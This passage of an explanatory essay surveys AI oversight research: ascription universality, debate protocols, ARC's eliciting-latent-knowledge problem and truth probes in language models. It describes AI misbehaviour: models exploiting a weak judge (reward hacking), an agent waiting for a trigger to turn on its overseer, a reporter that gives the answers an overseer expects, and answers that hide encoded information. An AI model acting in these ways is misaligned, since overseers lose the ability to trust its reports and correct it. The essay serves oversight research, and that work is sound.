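These proposals rely on the phrase "what the agent knows", which Christiano tried to make precise in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He defined a property called ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any simpler program, whatever beliefs one might reasonably attribute to that program.

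The overseer may be a person with helpers, and its beliefs are the answers it gives to questions. An agent might not answer honestly or might not use language at all, so Christiano allowed every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. One way is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and ask what it would have to believe for its moves to make sense. Another is to look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, we can fairly say the program knows the number is prime. Different methods may ascribe different beliefs to the agent, and the overseer has to be better informed than the agent under all of them.

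"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything. Even someone who learns a true fact will usually adjust some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano instead asked whom an observer would trust. Let $E$ be the observer's expectations, $E^1$ the overseer's and $E^2$ those ascribed to the agent. The overseer *dominates* the agent, from this observer's viewpoint, if

$$E[X\mid\Phi(E^1,E^2)]=E\big[E^1[X]\mid\Phi(E^1,E^2)\big]$$

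for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of expectations. In words, whatever the observer learns about the overseer's and the agent's opinions, her best estimate of $X$ is what she expects the overseer's estimate to be.

For example, suppose a trustee of the charity wants to know how much Plan P is worth, and she learns that the overseer's estimate is 4 and the agent's is 9. If the overseer dominates the agent, she should expect 4. If she learns only that the overseer's estimate is either 4 or 6, with equal probability, she should expect 5. Now suppose the overseer's estimate is 4 and the agent's is 1, and the trustee lowers her own estimate to 3 because she thinks the agent may know something about the plan that the overseer has missed. The left side of the equation is then 3 and the right side is 4, so dominance fails.

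No single overseer can dominate every program, because there is always a more sophisticated program. Christiano therefore used a family of overseers, $A[C]$, one for each program $C$. The family is ascription universal if $A[C]$ dominates $C$ for every $C$. In the idealised version, the overseer's resources depend only on how complex $C$ is. In the practical version, the overseer can also examine $C$ and perhaps the whole process that trained it. Christiano hoped that $A[C]$ would need only slightly more computing power than $C$.

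Dominance would solve informed oversight for the actions that the overseer rates. Suppose she rewards each action with her expectation of its true value, and the agent picks action $a_1$ over $a_2$ because $a_1$ earns more reward. Then she expects $a_1$ to be better. If she dominates the agent from an observer's viewpoint, that observer also expects $a_1$ to be better, even after learning everything the agent believes.

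The argument doesn't cover what the agent will do in situations that never arose in training. Suppose an agent behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody has publicly factored, and then acts against its overseer. During training the agent may have no plan to do this, in which case even an overseer who knew everything the agent knew couldn't learn of it from the agent's beliefs.

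### Problems with the definition

The first difficulty is that the result depends on the observer. The overseer has to know every fact the observer knows. A commenter noted that the equation fails if $X$ is a random number the observer has just thought of. A debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Paul's viewpoint unless he thinks Alice knows everything he knows. Christiano accepted that Google's engineers, for example, might be able to conclude that their system serves its users well while the users disagree.

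This dependence helps when the question concerns the treasurer's own interests. She knows she dislikes mortgages, so an overseer that is universal from her viewpoint must know it too. But if she is unsure how much she dislikes them, the definition requires the overseer to find out only if the agent knows.

The second problem is the word "reasonable". Christiano's test was that "the ascription itself isn't doing the 'hard work.'" A program that answers yes to every question does not believe Fermat's Last Theorem just because it answers yes to that one. It is less clear whether a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with two people in it, believes anything about those people. If it does, the overseer has to connect facts about atoms with facts about people before it can dominate the program.

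Another commenter argued that one can't deduce an imperfectly rational agent's beliefs from its behaviour without first assuming how it is irrational. Christiano replied that he did not need to find the agent's true beliefs, because the overseer has to compete with every reasonable interpretation. Adding arbitrary beliefs makes this no harder, he argued, since only beliefs that a program has done real work to get right are hard to match. His reply makes the definition more robust, but someone still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable.

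A program that earns trust in order to exploit it is harder to deal with. Suppose a program has answered a thousand checkable questions correctly. An overseer could conclude that its statements are true, or that they are true only when someone can check them. Both hypotheses predict the record perfectly, so if she favoured the first by nine to one at the start, she still should after the thousandth answer. Christiano thought the second hypothesis was probably not catastrophic unless the program was also working towards a bad outcome. In that case, the overseer has to know what is going on inside the program, which its answers don't reveal.

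If a program proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor because it has worked out that the backdoor will function, a universal overseer $A[C]$ has worked this out too. A program could still get past the overseer by luck, with an assumption that seems silly but turns out to be right. A developer who tries many programs and keeps the most successful might end up with such a program, so Christiano suggested applying the definition of universality to the whole selection process. He was most worried about programs that "just work" for reasons nobody can explain, because the overseer must then infer from their record alone what they know and whether to trust it.

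### Amplification and debate

Christiano's two main candidates for a universal overseer were amplification and debate. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the answers. The developer trains the model to produce the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with the improved model. The idealised limit, known as HCH, is a person who can consult copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. If each copy divides the library among ten others, six layers would be enough to check every book and find the plagiarised one, but this would take a million comparisons.

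Debate needs far fewer comparisons. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue over an answer while a person judges. If one debater submits a plagiarised analysis, the other can win by naming the book it was copied from, and the judge only has to compare the analysis with that book. The second debater can therefore supply the negative arguments, provided it knows which book to name.

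*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a large software change. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes what a library call does in one step. The author cites the documentation, and the critic answers that the installed version is different. The judge can now tell who is right by looking up a version number, without having to understand the whole change.

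The original theoretical result on debate concerns a judge who can solve only problems in P, which take a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the question. With perfect debaters, she can correctly judge any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that this works because the first debater has a winning strategy exactly when its answer is correct. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very few bits of the debate to reach the right verdict.

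Christiano did not think either method would be universal in practice without further ideas. Real debaters can't find the best argument effortlessly, as perfect debaters do. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* therefore argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Debate can fail even if both debaters know that the answer is wrong. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent can run the fast Miller–Rabin test, which shows that the number is not prime. But to win, the opponent must pick the range that contains a factor, and finding a factor is computationally infeasible. If it guesses, it has a one-in-ten chance of being right at each level of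 the argument, so its chance after six levels is one in a million. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

Their protocol changes who has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a subclaim she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The argument continues from that subclaim until it reaches a question a human can judge. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she got the direction right.

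In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each subclaim a probability of 0.9. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will usually choose a true subclaim, on which Bob is wrong by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick one level down, he is wrong by 0.01, so her obfuscated argument gains her almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. Let $d$ be the depth of the argument and let $\rho$ measure how easily errors in the subclaims overturn the conclusion. If every subclaim has probability at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. An honest Alice who knows the answers to her subclaims, and whose argument meets this stability condition, then expects at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$ against any Bob. And for every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

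$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta .$$

Bob can make $\eta$ as small as he likes by using more computation. An overseer can therefore tell from a high average reward that Alice is usually right.

An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a $\rho$ of 10. An argument that rests on a majority of the evidence is more robust. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority means discrediting a quarter of those studies, and $\rho$ is 4. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, an Alice who is always right may expect a reward of only 1/256. To keep $\eta$ at 5 percent of that, Bob needs a number of operations proportional to $1/\eta^2$, which is about 26 million. The bound also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims at each step, which is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues usually hold $q$ fixed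 however long the question is, so this factor doesn't grow. But longer questions need deeper arguments, and $\eta$ has to shrink as $d$ grows, so $1/\eta^2$ rises with the length of the question.

The protocol rejects Alice's answer, even when it is correct, if her only argument is unstable or she can't answer her own subclaims, because it can't distinguish her from someone hiding a flaw. The theorem also covers only questions for which both a yes and a no have proofs that someone with access to human judgement could check. If an agent really did draw its string at random, there is no known short proof that no $x$ produces the string, so the protocol doesn't guarantee the agent a reward. The mathematics could also contain mistakes. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

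The proof assumes that the human answers the final question correctly. That question might be how much a mortgage matters to the treasurer, and if she doesn't know, a debate that ends there can't give her a reliable answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for a person who may carry out a check wrongly, so it states its guarantees in terms of how often that happens and how often a check lets a false claim pass.

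### Debate in training

Google DeepMind has tested whether debate helps a weak judge train a stronger model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 66 percent of the problems itself. The stronger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

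In ordinary training, the judge saw only the model's solution. Its approval kept rising while the proportion of correct solutions fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded for lowering the judge's approval of the solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The developers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. On tasks without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training, so avoiding the decline matters more than reaching a slightly higher peak.

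The peak rose, but only from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they can cut off an explanation that the judge needs. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably produces a critic that exploits the judge by default, and report that Wells and colleagues saw this in a similar experiment.

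The critic is the same network as the model that wrote the solution, so it should have most of the same knowledge from training. But it doesn't have access to the private reasoning behind a particular solution. This may not matter much in mathematics, because an error is usually visible in the written solution. But in the library, the name of the copied book might appear only in the private reasoning.

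Evidence from human judges is encouraging but limited. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested people on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although a drop of that size could be chance.

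An opponent does seem to help the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews earlier experiments in which judges did worse when they heard from a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, than when they heard a debate. The adviser caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of four oversight games, the comparison most directly relevant to universality. For a given gap in ability between overseer and agent, debate succeeded more often than the other methods, but every method succeeded less often as the agent grew stronger. A universal overseer would need a method that keeps pace with the agent while using only slightly more resources.

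## Asking a model whether the diamond is still in the vault

Debate and amplification present an agent's knowledge to the overseer as arguments she can follow. It might take less work to train a part of the agent to answer her questions directly from its internal state, which must already contain whatever the agent has worked out about its plan. Christiano and colleagues explored this idea in December 2021 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded. They use the term *latent knowledge* for facts that a model represents and uses but does not state in its output, and they introduced the problem with a story about a vault.

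### The vault

The overseer keeps a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving parts. In the right combination, the parts can stop very sophisticated thieves, but she doesn't know how to operate them, so an AI system does it for her. She can watch the room through a camera.

The system has a predictor and a planner. The predictor takes the latest footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate samples of this predicted footage to train a reward model. The planner then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one with the highest predicted rating. The overseer is therefore checking the predicted outcome of the actions.

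She can understand some simple sequences, but she can judge the complicated ones only by their footage. One of these may trap a thief, while another may replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. In a crude example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The footage looks as good as if the diamond were safe, so the planner has no reason to prefer a plan that protects it.

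The overseer could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but didn't want to rely on it, because a capable enough planner might defeat every sensor. They also thought she would be in a dangerous position if she needed ever more sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

They proposed asking the predictor instead. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a photograph covers the lens, its calculations must represent the photograph somewhere. Whether the diamond is in the room is also an ordinary fact about the world, and easier to ask about than what the system is "trying" to do. If the answer is no, the overseer can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

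### Two reporters with the same score

A component called the *reporter* answers her questions. It shares the part of the predictor that infers what is happening, and the developer trains it on scenes that people can label with confidence. In these scenes, for example, a weak AI might operate the vault and tamper with the camera only in obvious ways. The developer hopes that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

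Christiano and colleagues test this hope by assuming that the predictor and the overseer reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram that uses probabilities to link each variable to the ones it depends on. The overseer's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space.

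Let $z$ be what the predictor has worked out about a scene, $a$ the actions, $v$ the predicted footage and $q$ a question. The reporter could learn to compute either

$$T(q,z)\qquad\text{or}\qquad H(q,a,v).$$

The *direct translator*, $T$, looks up the points in space where the predictor has placed the diamond and converts them into the overseer's terms. The *human simulator*, $H$, works out what the overseer would conclude from the actions and the footage, and answers with that. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" in three scenes.

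| What happens | Predicted footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trapdoor catches the thief | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| The thief covers the lens clumsily and takes the diamond | A hand, then a photograph | No | No |
| The thief covers the lens between two frames and takes the diamond | The diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

The training data can include the trapdoor and the clumsy theft, and both reporters answer correctly there. They differ only on the perfect theft, which the overseer can't label correctly. If she mislabels it "yes", the human simulator also answers "yes", while the direct translator answers "no" and loses a point. With 10,000 labelled scenes and ten such mistakes, the human simulator scores 10,000 and the direct translator 9,990.

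Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, and training a critic to point out how that person might be mistaken. But perfect labels would only make the competing reporters score equally well, and nobody knows which one training would then produce.

The overseer gets a belief check only if training produces the direct translator. If it produces the human simulator instead, she is back to an outcome check, much like the treasurer whose instrument gave back her own opinion.

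### Proposals and counterexamples

The researchers looked for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The world must be coherent, even if it is unlikely, and the reporter's answer in it must be plainly wrong even though the model has the information to answer correctly. The builder can then argue that the world is impossible or propose another method.

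One proposal was to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A human operator runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies this observer gets the label wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, one who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter matches every label but still misses an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

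The builder can then give the operator AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that debate and amplification work, and that the assistants honestly explain whatever they discover. The breaker replies that explaining may take more computation than predicting. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes that proteins fold into, but a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train. An overseer with only slightly more computing power than the agent would then run out of it before she understood everything the agent had learned. This directly challenges the hope behind ascription universality.

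Better data alone therefore did not seem to be enough, and the researchers turned to penalties on how the reporter works. Training would then minimise

$$L(r)+\lambda\,C(r),$$

where $L(r)$ measures reporter $r$'s errors on the labelled questions, $C(r)$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. When two reporters make equally few errors, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

An obvious choice for the penalty $C$ is complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and people's. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes up 50 megabytes. If the dictionary takes up 5 megabytes, the penalty selects the translator. If a larger predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields and the dictionary grows to 500 megabytes,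 the penalty selects the simulator.

Another option is to penalise a reporter for using late stages of the predictor's work. A predictor that works through events in order will reach the theft before the final footage. An honest reporter can answer at that point, while a simulator has to wait for the footage to see whether it reveals the theft. The breaker describes a robber who first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is altered, the overseer is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it, so a simulator can answer before an honest reporter.

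Many people who later sent proposals to ARC suggested rewarding answers that vary. The trapdoor and the perfect theft produce the same footage, so the human simulator gives the same answer to both, while the direct translator gives different answers. A developer could reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict from the footage or change when the predictor's internal state changes.

ARC's *ELK prize results* explains that a reporter can earn this reward without being honest. The reporter can work out which situations the overseer would consider possible given the footage, pick one at random, and describe it. To make the random choice, the reporter can use the predictor's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, as a seed.

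Suppose some footage is so blurred that the overseer thinks a theft is as likely as not, although thieves are actually behind only one in ten such scenes. The unpredictability of a yes-or-no answer, in bits, is

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the chance of a "no". Honest answers score $h(0.1)\approx0.47$ and random ones score $h(0.5)=1$, so the reward favours the random reporter. Its mistakes cost it nothing, because the overseer labels only scenes she is sure about. In the perfect theft she has no doubts at all, and the reporter tells her the diamond is safe.

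### The prize

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample already published, so that the breaker would have to assume something new about the world to defeat it. ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC published counterexamples to the main families of proposals along with the results, and a prize did not mean that a proposal worked. ARC found that most submissions explored ideas it had already considered.

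The largest group of prizewinning proposals tried to fix the reward for varied answers by requiring the answers to be useful to a second AI, which might, for example, use them to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should be easier to decode than random ones because they carry information in a simple form.

But a reporter can also encode information in its wording. It might answer "yes" when one number in the predictor's state is high and "yes, it is" when that number is low. ARC gave only honorable mentions to proposals that failed in this way. Stronger proposals restricted the wording and required answers to be consistent with one another. The reporter could still encode information in its answers about facts that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A developer can exclude irrelevant questions like that one, but the footage may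 also leave open whether someone has tampered with the camera. The reporter might then answer that question, the most important one, with whatever best encodes the information, whether or not it is true.

Other winners proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and updating the reporter a little for each one. An early predictor might be simple enough that translating it is the easiest way to answer. After that, staying honest might always take a smaller change than switching to simulation. ARC says many machine-learning researchers similarly believe that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest.

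ARC's counterexample is a predictor that at some point acquires a completely different way of modelling the world and gradually comes to rely on it. When the new method first appears, the reporter needs a second way to translate, and it may be easier to add a human simulator for that part. The reporter would then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge, and an overseer who had tested it only on the old part would have no warning of this.

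### From facts to interests

Even a perfect direct translator would give the overseer only facts, but she also wants to know whether a plan is good for her. Christiano and colleagues deliberately left that question out by limiting the problem to *narrow* elicitation, which covers questions she already understands and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened.

They illustrate the limit with an overseer who believes that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. The reporter doesn't have to teach her about viruses. But if someone replaces her chair with an identical one while she is out of the room, telling her that it looks the same because nobody touched it would be plainly false, even though some versions of the story may leave it debatable whether it is "the same chair".

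Questions about people work in a similar way. If the predicted footage shows people living healthy, happy lives, the overseer needs to know why. The ordinary explanation is that they have food and shelter and a working camera filmed them. But the camera may be pointing at a film, the people may be actors, or tiny machines may be controlling their neurons. The overseer only needs to learn from the reporter whether the ordinary explanation is true, so the reporter doesn't have to describe the machines.

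Christiano and colleagues thought this might be enough, because people who are safe and still able to deliberate can settle the harder questions later. They sketched how a planner might use that idea. The overseer compares possible versions of herself tomorrow and chooses one to trust. If locking a door means she gets fed, and leaving it open means she misses a meal, she will probably choose the version behind the locked door. That version chooses among versions of herself a day later, and so on:

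$$H_0\rightarrow H_1\rightarrow H_2\rightarrow\cdots\rightarrow H_{\text{limit}} .$$

The planner takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best. It can't predict her opinions in detail, but it may not have to, because whatever she ends up valuing, she will probably be glad that people stayed safe, kept their resources and left their options open.

Under this approach, the charity's treasurer would not have to know today how much a mortgage matters to her. As in Plan Q, the agent would leave the building alone and let her decide once she had thought about it. But the approach is less useful when a decision can't wait. If the charity needed money this month and could raise it only with a mortgage, the agent would have to act on what she believes now. Christiano and colleagues accept this limit. They assume that AI systems can do "the basics" by current moral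 standards while people work out the rest, and that keeping people safe and fairly happy is compatible with staying competitive.

The chain could also go wrong if someone influences a person along the way. In one of their examples, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement so carefully that, five years later, the person who saw it wants to devote her life to making paperclips. She could examine every day of those five years and find nothing wrong. Narrow elicitation would not reveal the manipulation, because she could not understand how it worked.

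Christiano and colleagues proposed comparing her with the versions of herself who saw other advertisements. Almost all of them think a world full of paperclips would be bad, so the planner should discount the one who doesn't. But sometimes the unusual version is the one to trust. If most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, the few who breathed normal air would be outnumbered, and the mad would win a majority vote. The planner therefore also needs some idea of which conditions people reason well in, and that is partly a judgement about values, which narrow elicitation was supposed to avoid.

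### Is the worst case too strict?

Astral Codex Ten warned readers that many of the breaker's objections would seem speculative or bizarre. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their example of a predictor that models the world in terms of low-level physics wasn't particularly realistic. A method that fails in one imaginable world might still work on every network anyone builds, and Christiano and colleagues took seriously the possibility that simply training on easy questions would be enough in practice.

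"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" defends its worst-case standard mainly on grounds of time. A method that depends on people keeping up with AI systems might fail soon after those systems overtake them, leaving too little time to develop another. Researchers can also test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and some of those ideas can concern models far more capable than any that exist. Experimenters who know of a counterexample also know what to look for.

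These are good reasons to do the research, but an overseer needs experiments on real models to estimate how likely her own reporter is to be a human simulator. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano guessed that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI had a 20 to 30 percent chance of breaking down before AI became broadly superhuman. That chance is large enough to justify preparing for the worst case, but not to justify rejecting every method that fails in it.

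The worst-case standard has also proved hard to meet. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. A later reviewer of *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, wrote that the problem was still open as far as they knew.

### Concepts that may not match

A direct translator can exist only if the predictor's concepts correspond in some way to the overseer's. The best predictor might have no variable for the diamond, for example. Christiano and colleagues call this lack of correspondence an ontology mismatch. They worried less about a predictor that models the world as atoms than about a messy network whose internal steps match no concept a person would recognise.

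They compared the overseer to people who receive the computer code for a simulation of their own universe. Discovering the universe's rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years. But by watching the code run and comparing it with the world they know, people might find how the two correspond in a few years, and the correspondence might be obvious once they saw it. They did not regard this comparison as a solution, because they wanted to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model.

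In the comments on the announcement, Charlie Steiner questioned whether "the same diamond" is a fact about the diamond. How people model the world affects what they count as the same, and a powerful search may find cases where the details of that model matter. Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's three writers, replied to a related question that people can understand that the diamond is gone even if the thief used technology nobody can understand.

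Ramana Kumar doubted that a question could be unambiguous if no possible observation would settle it. The reply was that one can imagine toy universes in which the diamond has plainly left the room but its owner could never find out. The researchers had no precise definition of "unambiguous", but they didn't think they needed one while every known method failed in clear cases.

The reply works well for diamonds but is harder to apply to whether someone is "safe" or "still able to deliberate", and the scheme for getting from facts to interests depends on those questions. Christiano and colleagues argued that if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. A cautious planner could therefore reject any future in which the answer is unclear. This would avoid some disasters, but it would also rule out futures that are merely strange, including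 some that people might have chosen after thinking about them.

### Explanations instead of answers

ARC has since moved away from training reporters. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) lists *Eliciting latent knowledge* as its starting point but notes that ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches described there. From late 2022, ARC concentrated on mechanistic anomaly detection. In the vault example, this would mean finding an explanation of why the predictor predicts a diamond in ordinary scenes. If it then predicted a diamond in a new scene for a different reason, the overseer would get a warning, without needing a reporter to translate that reason into her language.

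To do this, the Center needed a way to explain a network's behaviour, and in 2025 it adopted a more concrete test of whether it had one. According to *ARC progress update*, the aim became to understand a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. Random testing relies on the assumption that a network's unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already observed. That assumption fails when an overseer tests a human simulator only on easy scenes.

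ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by one of its researchers, shows the difference with a problem about whole numbers. Each number up to $2^{30}$, about 1.07 billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to 20. Ordinary sampling assumes that the other numbers behave like these, so it gives an estimate of 20/1,000, or 0.02. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and treats the scores as unrelated. The 1,000 known scores then give no information about the rest, so the estimate is $20/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000002. If the scores turn out to be related, ARC expects there to be an explanation that researchers can find and add to the estimate.

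The results so far come from simple or small models. In one study of small language models, ARC's estimates of the probability of rare outputs were more accurate than those from naive sampling, but no more accurate than those from a deliberate search for inputs that produce such outputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that clearly beat sampling on wide networks of a basic type. Those networks had random weights, so they had not learned anything an overseer might want to know.

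An explanation of a network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, so ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that an algorithm read it and calculate a quantity such as the chance of a catastrophe. The overseer would no longer have to understand the agent's beliefs or trust a reporter to translate them, but someone would still have to define a catastrophe in terms the algorithm can use.

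The *Mike's-Eye View* says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to. The answer its writer finds most plausible is to keep the user safe and leave hard questions to her future self, which is close to the answer from 2021. He also reports that anomaly detection has mostly been set aside for now, and that he can't explain how it would work.

Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, describes the research as a backup plan in case current methods fail. In *Returning to ARC* he argues that it depends on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. If the approach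 is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

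## Reading beliefs inside language models

ARC wants a method that would work on any network, however strange its concepts. Other researchers have tried simpler methods on existing language models, using questions whose answers they already knew. If a researcher can recover the right answer from a model's internal state even when the model gives a wrong one, an overseer has some reason to hope that she could do the same with an agent that knows more than she does.

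### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher who wants a probe for truth starts with statements that she knows to be true or false. She runs the model on each statement and records the activations $h$ at one layer, often at the last token. She then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

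$$\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the rater model. The language model itself doesn't change. Once she has the weights, she can apply them to new statements.

The simplest way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the probe multiplies the first activation by 2 and the second by 0. The point halfway between the averages scores 4, which is the cutoff. A new statement with activations (2.8, 7) scores 5.6, so the probe classes it as true.

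Like ARC's reporter, the probe may have learned to predict what most people would say instead of what is true. The researcher can tell only by testing it on cases where the two differ.

Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank false examples above true ones.

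### Truth without labels

People supply the labels, so a probe may learn their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the activations for each version. To remove the effect of the final word, it subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". It then fits a probe that gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, by minimising the average of

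$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term is the consistency condition, which requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term favors confident outputs. The total loss is 0.25 for the pair (0.5, 0.5) but only 0.05 for (0.9, 0.2). A probe that reversed every output could have an equally low loss, so Burns and colleagues counted whichever direction gave the higher accuracy.

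The tests covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of these datasets, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2 percent of the time, after correcting for a tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7 percent of the time.

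A second test bears more directly on hidden knowledge. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, hoping the model would imitate the errors. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Most of the other models were not misled, so the evidence that the method can find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one came mainly from UnifiedQA.

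A probe could satisfy the consistency condition by tracking a person's opinion instead of the truth, because someone who accepts a statement usually rejects its negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a related weakness. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the final word, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

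### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created a larger set of cases in which the right answer and the model's answer differ. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to make 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 34 + 25 = 69 true and 34 + 25 = 59 false.

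The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. With Alice, the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe could learn to follow either one, much as the two reporters in the vault story score the same on easy scenes. With Bob, a probe that follows the output gets the wrong answer. The researchers measured how much of the difference a probe recovered:

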